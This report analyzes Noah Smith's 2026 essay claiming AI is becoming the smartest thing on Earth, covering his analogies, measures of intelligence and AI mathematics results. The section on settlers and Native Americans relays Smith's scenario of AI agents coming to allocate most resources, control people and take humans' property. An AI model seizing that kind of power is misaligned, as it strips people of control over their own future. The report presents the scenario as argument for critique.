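# Noah Smith's 2026 essay "You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth"

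## What the essay says and how it argues

*You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* is an essay by Noah Smith, an American economist and blogger. It appeared on 13 February 2026 in Noahpinion, the newsletter he writes for a living. Smith argues that humans are no longer the most intelligent things on the planet, or soon will not be, because artificial intelligence (AI) is overtaking them, and that humanity's destiny is therefore now mostly outside its control. A reader could accept the first claim, about ability, and still reject the second, about power. Smith draws on mathematics competitions, software and investment figures to support the first, and on pets and colonial history to support the second.

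Most of what Smith calls AI is large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce language, including computer code. An agent is an AI system that uses tools and takes many steps by itself to finish a task. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system.

### Smith, Shumer and February 2026

Smith is not an AI researcher. As he tells readers in *So, what is Noahpinion anyway?*, he studied physics in college, did a PhD in economics at the University of Michigan, taught finance at Stony Brook University and wrote a column for Bloomberg Opinion, which he left in late 2021 to blog full time. He calls Noahpinion a techno-optimist blog, meaning that he expects new technology to matter more than most people realize, and usually to do more good. His audience is large. The podcast host Liron Shapira, in *This Top Economist's P(Doom)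 Just Shot Up 10x!*, an interview with Smith from soon after the essay, put it at 441,000 subscribers. (P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or the collapse of civilization.)

Regular readers had little reason to expect a gloomy essay. Smith (2025) wrote in *My thoughts on AI safety*, posted on 15 December 2025, that a godlike AI's behavior seems unknowable at first, as if ants five million years ago had asked what humans would one day do to their anthills. But he later summarized the post as arguing that such an AI would probably live in peace with people.

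The essay came out during a public quarrel about AI. "Something Big Is Happening", an article by Matt Shumer, chief executive of the small AI company OthersideAI, had gone viral on Tuesday 10 February. It has reportedly drawn more than 80 million views since. In *Something big is happening in AI*, the shortened version that Fortune ran the next day, Shumer (2026) asks readers to think back to February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and anyone who stockpiled toilet paper looked odd. He thinks AI is at the same stage, and that what follows will be much bigger than Covid.

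Shumer's main evidence is his own job. He describes the app he wants in plain English, leaves his computer for four hours and comes back to a finished product. The AI writes tens of thousands of lines of code, opens the app, clicks through the buttons and fixes what does not work. He expects lawyers, accountants, doctors and analysts to have the same experience, and says the people who build these systems expect this within one to five years. He also repeats a prediction by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs in that time. Much of the rest is advice to pay $20 a month for the best models, experiment for an hour a day, build up savings and be careful with new debt.

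Reactions to Shumer's article split immediately. According to Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?*, some people took it as a real warning, while others saw an advertisement or "AI-generated word salad". In *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing...*, a reply that Fortune ran on 20 February, Chilson and Frazier (2026) agreed that AI can complete long and complex tasks at record speed but called most of the rest of the article irresponsible. Smith, by contrast, recommended the article, although he called it simplified and "hand-wavey" and Shumer "a bit of a huckster". He added that if anything it understates how fast and how far things are changing.

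Smith builds on Shumer but changes the subject. Shumer writes to individuals about their work and advises them to start early. He says that he and most of the industry have almost no influence over what is coming, but he thinks a few hundred researchers at a handful of companies do. Smith thinks the jobs question is too small, and he argues that even those researchers will not keep their influence for long.

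### From the rabbit to the tiger

Smith opens with an accident from the day before, when his pet rabbit tried to bite a towel out of its way and bit his finger instead. The cut needed only washing, ointment and a band-aid. He writes that he would be dead if the rabbit had been a tiger. People mostly keep pets that are smaller and weaker than they are, because they can train such animals and, if necessary, hold them down. Nobody has had to apply this principle to intelligence before, because humans have been the most intelligent thing on Earth since long before recorded history.

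The rabbit anecdote is the only thing in the opening pages that connects being outmatched with being in danger. The danger it illustrates doesn't require an AI that hates people. Smith says twice that the rabbit meant no harm. The bite was trivial because the animal was small, and a tiger that was merely moving a towel could have taken his hand off.

Smith's first claim is that humans will lose their place as the smartest type of thing on Earth at some point "in the next couple of years", and arguably have lost it already. He concedes that intelligence, unlike distance and time, has no single undisputed measure, and that AI does not think the way humans do. But he argues that AI can win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad (a contest for secondary-school students), solve difficult outstanding mathematical problems "all on its own", and get A's in graduate school classes.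 He points out that most humans can do none of these things.

To the objection that a machine which does all this still doesn't think, Smith replies, "Intelligence is as intelligence does." He compares AI to submarines, which outrun any fish without paddling fins, and to airplanes, which fly higher and faster than any bird without flapping their wings. In the same way, he argues, AI may never think as people do, but that doesn't limit what it can accomplish. He allows that the human way of thinking is special and worth valuing, but denies that this makes it more effective.

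Smith is choosing what "intelligence" will mean here, and he states that choice more than he argues for it. The choice sets aside questions about understanding and consciousness and leaves only performance. His comparisons make it seem natural, partly because speed and altitude can each be measured on a single scale, although Smith has just said that intelligence can't be.

Next, Smith writes that humans still do some cognitive things better than AI, but that this "will probably not last", because the world's whole system of technological innovation is now working on AI and shows no sign of slowing. His main example is long tasks, since until recently AI systems could not work on one thing for long. He reproduces a chart of the METR curve from the AI researcher Noam Brown. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and the curve shows a steep rise in the length of the software tasks that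 AI can complete, measured by the time a human would need for them.

Smith sees the rise as the cause of vibe coding, the practice of making software by describing it to an AI that writes the code. He cites two news stories from that week. A co-chief executive of Spotify, the music streaming company, said its best developers no longer write code. And journalists at the television network CNBC, with no coding experience, vibe-coded a copy of Monday, a work-management app, after which the share price of its maker "promptly crashed". Human engineers still check what the AI writes, but Smith expects that to become uneconomical because AI-written software, though never perfect, will be consistently better than human work and far cheaper.

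He adds that AI is increasingly writing the next version of itself, and that humans may not be involved for much longer. Eight days before the essay appeared, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) had described a new coding model as the company's first to be "instrumental in creating itself".

Smith then bases his forecast on compute. A second chart, from Bloomberg, shows the resources that the world is preparing to put into AI, which Smith says dwarf everything spent so far. He argues that AI's abilities grow with compute, and that this year's compute will be much greater than the amount that produced AI's present feats, with another increase next year. Meanwhile, AI will search for better algorithms, which will get more out of each unit of compute. Smith expects growth to compound because these steps reinforce one another.

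Smith lists two remaining weaknesses. AI lacks long-term memory, and it cannot pick up a new skill while it works, as a new employee would. He thinks engineers will solve both "eventually", a much looser timeframe than the "couple of years" he gave for the main claim. He also predicts that AI will act alone for longer stretches with fewer human decisions, and that heavy investment in robots will give it more control of the physical world.

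After the remarks on Shumer, Smith restates the first claim for humanity as a whole. He says that humans no longer are, or soon will not be, the most intelligent beings on the planet "in any meaningful functional sense of the word", and that this matters more than lost jobs, mass welfare or endless free software. He ends the free part of the essay by saying that everyone will be sleeping next to a tiger for the rest of our lives.

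### The Sioux, the settlers and the hopeful ending

The essay is paywalled after the tiger line, and most of the case for the second claim is in that part. This report's account of it relies on two later texts. Smith summarized the essay a few days later in Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, and the Chinese business and technology site Huxiu described it in *迎接被深度“去权”的未来* (roughly "Meeting a future of deep disempowerment") on 11 September 2026.

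The Chinese article, from Huxiu, retells the opening faithfully, down to the towel, but needs some care because it mixes Smith's argument with remarks by the economist Tyler Cowen, a Wall Street Journal piece and a good deal of commentary. It also exaggerates at least one claim. Smith wrote of difficult outstanding problems, while Huxiu has AI solving mathematical problems of Millennium level, a reference to seven famous questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Smith's free text contains no such line. The article is more reliable on the central comparison with Native Americans, because Smith uses that comparison in his own summary and takes the essay's epigraph from Charlo, a Native American leader, who likens the newcomer to a day already gone and adds that "night enters our future with him." Huxiu is the only source for the finer details.

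According to Huxiu, Smith compares people who ask whether AI will take their jobs to a Sioux tribesman in 1840 who asks whether the white settlers will take his buffalo. The settlers will take them, but he has asked the wrong question, because they have come to build a new civilization, with a new economy, on the land where the buffalo live, rather than to get buffalo.

Smith thinks the best historical parallel to humanity's present position is the arrival of Europeans in North America. He stresses that he is comparing whole systems, not the intelligence of individuals. Europeans had writing, corporations, shipbuilding, advanced metallurgy and disciplined bureaucracies. Native Americans soon learned to use guns and horses, but they could not close the gap by adopting one piece at a time. Smith argues that Native Americans lost control of their destiny for good the day Europeans landed. He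 recalls a scene in the film *The Last of the Mohicans* that, according to Huxiu, draws on a speech Charlo gave in 1876 about the coming of the white man.

Native Americans survived as peoples, though their numbers collapsed, and several million of them live in North America five centuries later. But they lost the power to decide their own future. Writers on AI usually call this kind of loss disempowerment, meaning that humanity loses the ability to decide its own future but may well survive. In a later post on Noahpinion, Smith distinguishes AI that would kill people from AI that would leave them "comfortably impotent", which is the kind his essay is about.

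Huxiu also reports that Smith expects an increasingly independent network of AI agents, spread across the world, to end up deciding where most of the planet's resources go. The network may also control people, directly or indirectly. He thinks this could happen within a few decades if the present exponential growth continues, though bottlenecks could delay it. But he holds that people now know how to reach superhuman intelligence by adding more compute, and that sooner or later they will.

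Smith then argues that people can't count on either demand for a human touch, in nursing, art or cooking, or generous government welfare to support them. Both require customers or governments to have something to pay with, and under AI rule, he argues, humans would have only as much as AI permits. Humans now own all the world's property, but Smith thinks an intelligence so far ahead of them would almost certainly find a way to change that. Shapira recalled that as recently as December 2025, Smith had still expected plentiful, well-paid jobs for humans alongside vastly superhuman AI.

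For the ending there is Smith's own word. He writes on Noahpinion that he closed on a hopeful note: superintelligence, by which he means AI that surpasses humans across the board, could save people from low fertility, from "fascist overlords" and from the end of scientific discovery by humans. He likens that future to the Culture novels of Iain M. Banks, in which AIs run a civilization and look after a mostly useless humanity. He also calls it a much kinder version of the way the United States treats Native Americans now. So even the happy ending keeps the settlers in charge. (He later blamed some of the essay's gloom on a bad mood; his rabbit was sick.)

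### The argument in steps

Smith does not number his premises. Laid out in order, with the second group resting mostly on the reported part of the essay, they come to this:

1. For all of recorded history, and long before it, humankind was the most intelligent thing on Earth.
2. What counts as intelligence is what a thing can do, however it does it.
3. AI already does things that demand intelligence and that most people cannot do.
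4. AI will probably catch up where humans still lead, because investment, compute and AI's own research keep pushing it forward.

*First conclusion:* humans are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth, or soon will not be.

5. People are safe beside another kind of being when they can restrain it, and they cannot count on restraining one that outmatches them.
6. When a far more capable system arrives, the weaker side loses control of its future even if it survives.
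7. AI agents will act with less and less human direction and will come to allocate most of the world's resources.

*Second conclusion:* humanity's destiny is mostly out of its hands.

Whether the feats are as impressive as Smith makes them sound, and whether the settlers are a fair comparison, are questions for later. These are the pieces of evidence he brings:

| Evidence in the essay | What Smith uses it to show |
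|---|---|
| Gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad | AI can do what most people cannot |
| Outstanding mathematical problems that AI solved alone | AI can do what most people cannot |
| A's in graduate school classes | AI can do what most people cannot |
| The METR curve | AI is losing a main weakness, its trouble with long tasks |
| Spotify's developers, who no longer write code | AI is taking over software engineering |
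| The CNBC journalists' copy of Monday | People with no training can now make software |
| AI's part in writing its own next version | Progress may soon need fewer people |
| Bloomberg's chart of planned resources | Compute will grow, and AI's abilities with it |
| European settlement of North America, as Huxiu reports it | A weaker side can survive and still lose its future |

The title is much bolder than the text. "You are no longer" is an unqualified claim about the present, but in the body Smith commits himself only to "the next couple of years" and says the claim is "arguably" true now. This changes what he has to prove. The feats of early 2026 must be enough to show that humans have already been surpassed. If humans are only about to be surpassed, those feats matter less and the argument depends almost entirely on his forecast, which is qualified by "probably" for the skills humans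 still have and by an undated "eventually" for memory and learning.

The second conclusion is hedged differently. The essay's subtitle describes humanity's destiny as "(mostly)" out of our hands, which qualifies how much control people lose, rather than how likely they are to lose it. Smith is reportedly almost certain that they will. According to Huxiu, he calls the loss very probable and only a matter of time, and in his summary on Noahpinion he writes that humanity will "inevitably" lose its power.

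Smith also changes which humans he compares AI with, and this shift is easier to miss because no hedge marks it. After listing the three feats, he observes that most people cannot match them, but by the end of the free text he says that humans in general have lost their place as the most intelligent beings on the planet. Some teenagers win gold medals at the Olympiad, and plenty of students get A's in graduate school, so an AI that does both has beaten the average person and matched a talented minority. Only the open problems directly test AI against the best human minds, since no mathematician had solved them. Smith's own comparison with a submarine that is faster than *any* fish sets this higher standard. The "you" of the title is a single reader, and the title could be true of that reader but false of the species. When Smith turns to the settlers, he compares whole societies, in which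 any one person's cleverness hardly counts.

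## What it means to be the smartest

Smith's first claim depends on the word "smartest", which he never defines. He relies instead on a comparison with submarines. The comparison is more than forty years old, and Edsger Dijkstra, who made it famous, used it to make a narrower point.

### Submarines and fish

In November 1984 the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra gave the keynote address, *The threats to computing science*, at a computing conference in Austin, Texas. He complained that the founders of computing had confused everyone about what their subject was. He said John von Neumann had drawn wild analogies between computers and brains, and Alan Turing had looked for a way to settle whether machines can think, a question Dijkstra thought "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim".

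This was hard on Turing, who had himself rejected the question of whether machines can think. In his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he wrote that if the everyday use of words settled the question, an opinion poll could answer it, which he thought absurd. He asked instead whether a machine could pass for a person in a typed conversation.

Smith added the race between submarine and fish; Dijkstra was not arguing that machines were better. Later in the same talk, Dijkstra mocked the "dogma" that machines do everything better and more cheaply than people, and complained that the worst manuscripts he had to review were written on word processors.

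Dijkstra's own point holds up. If two systems reach the same result, how they got there doesn't change it. Nintil's blog essay *All aboard the Turing Submarine* objects that "swimming" usually means moving parts of the body to get through water, and that dismissing debate about what a machine is really doing is a mistake. That is a fair reply to anyone who uses Dijkstra's line to end an argument about understanding or consciousness, but it mostly doesn't apply to Smith's claim, which is about what AI can accomplish.

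However, the comparison doesn't show that speed is the only ability that counts. A trout can also live in a shallow stream, turn in its own length and find its own food, and there is no agreed way to combine these abilities with its speed into one score. A claim about "the smartest type of thing" needs a similar way to combine different mental abilities.

### A formula and its weights

The best-known attempt to supply one comes from two AI researchers, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, went through dozens of experts' definitions and boiled them down to a general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Like Smith, they do not care whether a system looks intelligent on the inside. They then turned the phrase into mathematics:

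$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, which here means anything that chooses actions, whether a person or a program. It looks at everything that has happened so far and picks what to do next.
- $\mu$ is an environment, such as a game or a job, which answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
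- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight that the environment gets. Every extra bit of complexity halves it.
- $\sum$ is the instruction to add up the weighted results over all of $E$, and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the total, the agent's "universal intelligence".

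An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments to reward the use of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. When an intelligence test shows the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the accepted answer is 10, even though a longer formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

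The measure gives specialized systems low scores. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, played superbly but scores very low because it could do nothing else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have worked before, since that program can learn a little in almost any environment. They add that Garry Kasparov, the chess champion, would still be formidable if the rules changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it. By this standard, an argument like Smith's has to show that AI does well at many kinds of tasks, because excelling at one counts for very little.

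However, nobody can use the formula to answer his question, because $K$, and therefore the score, is impossible to compute exactly. Legg and Hutter do not know how well a human would do. They suspect the brain is so specialized for handling human senses that a person might not score much higher than some learning algorithms.

The formula is more useful for showing where people disagree. Suppose that an AI and a human expert each take two tests, with invented scores:

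| | First task | Second task | Average at equal weights | Average at weights of 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 95 | 40 | 67.5 | 73 |
| Expert | 60 | 80 | 70 | 68 |

The expert wins when the tasks are weighted equally but loses once the first task's weight passes about 0.53. Neither contestant's performance has changed and the measurements contain no error, so the choice of weights determines the winner.

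Legg and Hutter hoped to avoid leaving that choice to people by basing the weights on computation itself. They didn't fully succeed. They admit that changing the reference computer can change the ranking of two agents, though they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent ones. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that the effect can be extreme even for AIXI, an idealized agent that earns the highest possible score under the original measure. A different choice of weights can push AIXI arbitrarily close to the bottom, and any computable agent can come arbitrarily close to the top under a suitable choice. One of their constructions puts heavy weight on a world where the slightest departure from a fixed set of rules means zero reward forever, so obedience earns more than cleverness. Leike and Hutter call the score "entirely subjective".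 Their examples are deliberately perverse, but nobody has found a natural reference computer that would rule them out.

Even the ordinary weights are odd. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet an agent's score depends almost completely on the few with a complexity of 100 or less. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor that the weights are based on.

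AI would rank above humans under every weighting of cognitive abilities only if it were at least as good at all of them. Smith says humans still do some cognitive things better, so his claim that they are "no longer" the smartest depends on a judgment about which abilities count for more.

### Rankings and amounts

Mike Brock, who writes the newsletter Notes from the Circus, argues in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (2026) that nobody has ever shown that intelligence comes in amounts. He uses a test from the psychologist Joel Michell, who held that instances of a quantity must be possible both to put in order and to add together, as short lengths make up a longer one. IQ fails this test. An IQ score gives a person's distance from the average of some group, and 140 is not twice 70 because "twice" has no meaning on that scale. Brock compares it with the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals from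 1 to 10 by which one scratches which. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard as corundum.

Brock is criticizing people such as Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources behind it. He has a strong case against that sort of statement, but "smartest" describes a rank. Diamond is the hardest mineral on the Mohs scale whether or not anyone can say by how much. Similarly, a reader could accept everything Brock says about amounts of intelligence and still ask who ranks first.

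A bigger problem for Smith is that the scratch test puts minerals in a single order. Diamond scratches topaz, never the reverse, but an AI and a person can each outperform the other depending on the task. A rough overall ranking is tolerable for people because, as Brock recounts, the psychologist Charles Spearman found in 1904 that a child who was strong in one type of mental test was usually strong in the others. An AI's abilities need not be correlated in this way. Writers on AI use the term "jagged intelligence" for ability that is far above the human level at some tasks and below it at others.

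Brock thinks setting the weights by economic value would be worse than the problem it is meant to solve. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition has the advantage of being checkable, but prices change with demand, and as Brock says, a translator doesn't become less intelligent when machine translation lowers her rates.

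### Smarter than whom?

Even if people agree on which tasks to count and how to weight them, the claim that AI is smarter than humans could mean that it is smarter than a typical person, the best person in each field, or people working together with their tools. The evidence for the first of these is much better than the evidence for the last.

In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, four scholars at the University of California, San Diego, led by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, argued that LLMs already have general intelligence to the extent that individual humans do, according to Erika Johnson's account for the university. They require breadth, meaning ability across many domains, and depth, meaning strong performance within each. They don't require perfection or mastery of every subject, because no person has either, or a body, since Stephen Hawking did physics almost entirely through text and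 a speech synthesizer.

Chen and his colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. Above it come gold-medal performance at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The top tier is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few humans ever make. They held that the leading models had reached the first two. (By Smith's later account an AI model has since disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in mathematics, so the top tier is no longer safely human either.)

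The fairest point Chen's group makes is that critics often demand more of a machine than of any human. But Chen says the debate often confuses general intelligence with superintelligence, and his group argues only that machines have the first. If the group is right, machines have equaled human intelligence but not necessarily surpassed it.

Superintelligence usually means AI that exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive domains, as Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* describes it. No single person is the best in all those domains. The best mathematician and the best novelist, for example, are different people. An AI that came second to a human in every field would therefore not qualify, even though no person has ever ranked that high in every field.

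The last comparison is with people in groups. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) doubt that "human scale" has a clear meaning, since human intelligence is already a property of groups. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy, and conclude that the system was functionally smarter than he was. They think earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of joining minds, such as language, writing and bureaucracy, rather than from better brains.

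This makes Smith's claim harder to support, because a machine could outperform any one scribe without outperforming the granary, let alone modern science. But Evans and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI. They report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 do better on hard problems because they generate something like a debate among several points of view, and that nobody trained them to do so. An agent can also make copies of itself, give them separate jobs and combine the results. Evans and colleagues expect billions of people to work with hundreds of billions of agents, in mixtures they call centaurs, where most of the minds would not be biological. If that happens, it may make little sense to ask whether humans or AI are smarter, since both would be parts of the same system.

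The network scientist Petter Holme, who admires Evans, answered the group's essay in a blog post, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*. He points out that groups also produce collective stupidity, and that science seems to get less for its money as it grows. He suggests that collective intelligence and collective stupidity may now roughly cancel out, in which case crowds of agents would face the same limit as crowds of people, but he says nobody knows. He also thinks people should stop arguing from analogies with human society, and admits that he has just done it himself. His warning is a reason to doubt that a million agents must be smarter than one, but it gives no reason to think that human groups have an advantage.

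Another difficulty in comparing AI with groups of people is deciding which tools the groups may use. A team that may use AI can always submit the AI's answer unchanged, so a sensible team should never do worse than AI alone, and AI could never "win", however good it became. A better question for such a team is whether the people improve on the AI's answer.

### Superintelligence by addition

In March 2026, a few weeks after the tiger essay, Smith wrote *Superintelligence is already here, today*, which Asia Times republished. The post argues that current AI is already superintelligent, a bolder claim than the tiger essay's "in the next couple of years". Smith makes this argument without claiming that AI reasons better than people.

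Smith says that a hundred years ago, most people would have counted fast calculation and a good memory as parts of intelligence. After computers beat everyone at both, people began to reserve the word for what machines still couldn't do, such as using language and spotting complex patterns. LLMs can now do most of that at roughly the human level, and they keep all the strengths that computers already had. They may have added only the "last mile" to what computers could do. In his view, the combination of old and new abilities lets them read a whole scientific literature in minutes, be experts in every complex subject at once, and work on a proof without sleeping, none of which a human can do.

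Smith admits that AI is jagged, meaning its abilities are uneven, but says humans are too. He says that chimpanzees outperform people in working memory and game theory, and that his rabbit can distinguish sounds far more finely than he can, yet nobody concludes that humans aren't truly intelligent. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) similarly ask whether humans have general intelligence at all, and consider AGI a flawed idea even in its most coherent form.

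Smith's animal examples show that a species can dominate without being the best at everything, but not which abilities matter for dominance. A rabbit's hearing never threatened human dominance because hearing isn't how humans became dominant. For the analogy to work, the things people still do better than AI would have to be useful but not decisive in the same way. Some of Smith's readers thought these abilities mattered more than that. In the comments on Noahpinion, a physicist who agreed with the post, and who had spent months on a project with GPT-5.2, wrote that AI cannot properly learn from experience as it goes along. The model did in minutes what takes a doctoral student days, but it also made "bone-headed assumptions" that no human would. Another reader asked why the physicist was working at all if AI was superintelligent.

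Others objected to the word "superintelligence". One commenter wrote that it normally means a general intelligence more powerful than human intelligence, and that a jagged system well below people on many common-sense tasks doesn't fit. Another accepted Smith's argument about combined abilities but found the label "rhetorically fun and strategically risky", because it leads people to argue about its meaning.

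They have a point, and one of Smith's own examples supports it. He recalls that in the 1970s mathematicians used a computer to prove the four-color theorem by checking a huge number of cases, a mental task that people could not have done. If doing something no human mind can do were enough for superintelligence, computers would have qualified about fifty years ago. Smith's argument therefore depends on the combination of abilities, and he is right that this combination is new. Whether it counts as superintelligence depends, again, on how much weight each ability gets.

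### A ceiling on intelligence

In the March post, Smith also concedes that AI may never get much better than people at judgment, intuition and conversation, because humans may already be close to the best possible. Many believers in superintelligence would not concede this. Smith's example is Terence Tao, often called the greatest living mathematician, who sounds superhuman when discussing mathematics but like "a fairly smart normal dude" when discussing where to get lunch.

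François Chollet, a researcher who specializes in measuring what AI can do, made a more general version of the argument that same month, in posts that Smith later quoted on Noahpinion. Chollet says intelligence is a "conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". Alex Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* explains the ratio as how efficiently a system turns experience into models that work in new situations. A system that needs ten examples to learn what another learns from a thousand has the better ratio. Chollet compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, because past a certain point the ball can't get much rounder. He grants that clever individuals aren't quite at the limit and that machines will also be faster and have perfect memories. But he doesn't count those advantages as intelligence, and he thinks people can get most of them from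 external tools.

So Chollet and Smith disagree more about what to call the machines than about the machines themselves. Smith's case rests mainly on speed and memory, which Chollet's ratio leaves out. Legg and Hutter's measure would count speed and memory wherever they earned an agent more reward, and it ignores how much computing the agent uses. It also has a ceiling, because no agent can score higher than AIXI, but the existence of a ceiling doesn't show how close humans are to it.

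Towell doubts that human minds are near it in general. He cites the No Free Lunch theorem, a mathematical result that no method is best at all possible problems, and concludes that our minds are close to it only where evolution tested them. The theorem doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it covers every conceivable problem and the real world may contain only some of them. His argument about notebooks is better. A person can write down 500 variables but still think about only seven or so at a time, and so can't see a pattern that exists only across all 500. His example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, a problem that people with supercomputers failed to solve for decades. If he is right, people can't make up for a machine's larger working memory by keeping better notes.

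Smith's own reply to Chollet is similar, suggesting that some regularities in nature may be too complicated for one person to grasp or explain to another, so adding more people to the team won't help. AI could exploit them anyway, as it already does with the regularities of human language. Smith calls these complicated regularities "cloud laws" and doesn't claim to know how many there are.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Smith quotes in the same post, expect humans to remain competitive with AI for another reason. They think chance limits how well anyone can do at many real-world tasks, and that trained people are already close to that limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly in teams, at forecasting events such as elections. Unlike most statements about intelligence, this prediction could be clearly disproved.

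### Versions that evidence can settle

Two versions of Smith's claim are not worth testing. "AI can do some mental task that no human can" has been true since the four-color theorem at the latest. "AI is better at every mental task" fails on a single counterexample, and humans themselves would fail it against Smith's chimpanzees. The useful versions lie between them, and each names an opponent:

| Version of the claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
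|---|---|---|
| AI is smarter than a typical person | AI wins most of a broad set of tasks that ordinary adults also attempt | Ordinary adults keep winning a large share of everyday tasks |
| AI is smarter than the best person in each field | AI beats champions, or solves problems that defeated specialists, in nearly every field on a list | Whole fields remain where specialists do better |
| AI is smarter than people working together with the software of 2021 | AI alone completes long projects better than skilled teams do | Teams finish projects that AI cannot |
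| People add nothing to AI | Mixed teams do no better than AI alone | Mixed teams do better |

Anyone running such a test has to choose the tasks and their weights before seeing the scores, or the weights will decide the result, as they did with the invented expert. They also have to state how much time and money each side may spend. An AI that needs a thousand attempts to win still wins by Legg and Hutter's definition, but an employer might not count that as a win.

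The title of Smith's essay requires only the first row to be true. His larger claim about humanity as a whole requires at least the third, because people working together with tools were previously the smartest thing on the planet.

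## Contests, examinations and open mathematical problems

Smith gives his evidence of what AI can already do in a single sentence, where he writes that it can win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, solve difficult open problems by itself, and get A's in graduate school. When he wrote this in February 2026, the medals were real, but most of the solved problems were easier than "difficult" implies, and he named no source for the grades. He exaggerated what AI had done, but he was only a few months early, because by the end of November it had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics.

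### Olympiad medals and graduate grades

Contestants at the Olympiad have two sessions of four and a half hours to write full proofs for six problems. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental LLM had scored 35, exactly the threshold for gold. Both models worked from the ordinary wording of the problems and kept to the students' time limit. Both solved five problems and failed the sixth. (A year earlier, Google DeepMind's systems had earned 28 points, enough for silver, but people had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days.)

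Olympiad officials graded Google DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI asked three former medalists to grade its own. Gregor Dolinar, the Olympiad's president, said the organizers could not verify how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had helped. About a tenth of the 630 human contestants also won gold, and five of them had perfect scores, so the models had matched very talented teenagers but not the best of them.

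Smith names no university, course or study to support his claim about grades, but it is plausible. In 2025 researchers at the University of Maryland's law school reported that o3, an OpenAI model, earned grades from A+ to B on eight of the school's final exams. But a law student's exam grade is useful mostly for predicting how the student will cope with real clients. An LLM may lack the other abilities that usually accompany good grades in a person, so an A is weaker evidence that an LLM would cope with clients than that a student would.

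### The Erdős problems

Open problems are a harder test, since no examiner has the answer in a drawer. In early 2026 the best-known AI successes of this kind were with the Erdős problems, about 1,179 conjectures by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Smith himself, in the March post that Asia Times republished, says they are neither the hardest problems in mathematics nor the most interesting. He quotes an article in The Atlantic, which reported that AI tools had helped to move about 100 of them into the "solved" column since October 2025. That figure combines three kinds of help:

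- Mostly, AI did a powerful literature search and turned up relevant work that mathematicians had already published.
- In many cases, an LLM combined existing theorems into a new or better solution, often in conversation with a mathematician.
- In at least two cases, an LLM produced an original proof of a problem that nobody had solved, with little human input.

Smith also quotes a report that Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system, solved four Erdős problems autonomously, so the description "all on its own" was true of a few problems.

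Calling the problems "difficult" is harder to defend. Terence Tao, who started the webpage behind the count, told The Atlantic that a small core of the Erdős problems is famous and the rest are obscure. He said AI was working through the obscure ones and "knocking off the easiest", and that no human would go through 1,000 problems to pick the 12 easiest. Many of these problems had stayed open because specialists gave priority to other work, so solving them is weak evidence that AI can outdo those specialists.

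### From May to November 2026

*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on 20 May OpenAI announced the first solution by an LLM to a fairly famous mathematical problem. Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and had conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*. OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture. Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation* quotes the mathematician Tim Gowers as saying that the model had used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but that the solution itself belonged to no human. Most human proofs also build on other people's mathematics.

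AI also disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns sets of polynomials, formulas that use only addition and multiplication. The conjecture held that if a certain combination of the polynomials' rates of change (their Jacobian determinant) is a constant other than zero, then another set of polynomials can always undo what the first set does. Finding the single counterexample needed to refute it took 87 years, but checking one is a routine matter of computing the determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output. Smith adds that Tao used AI to help him understand the solution.

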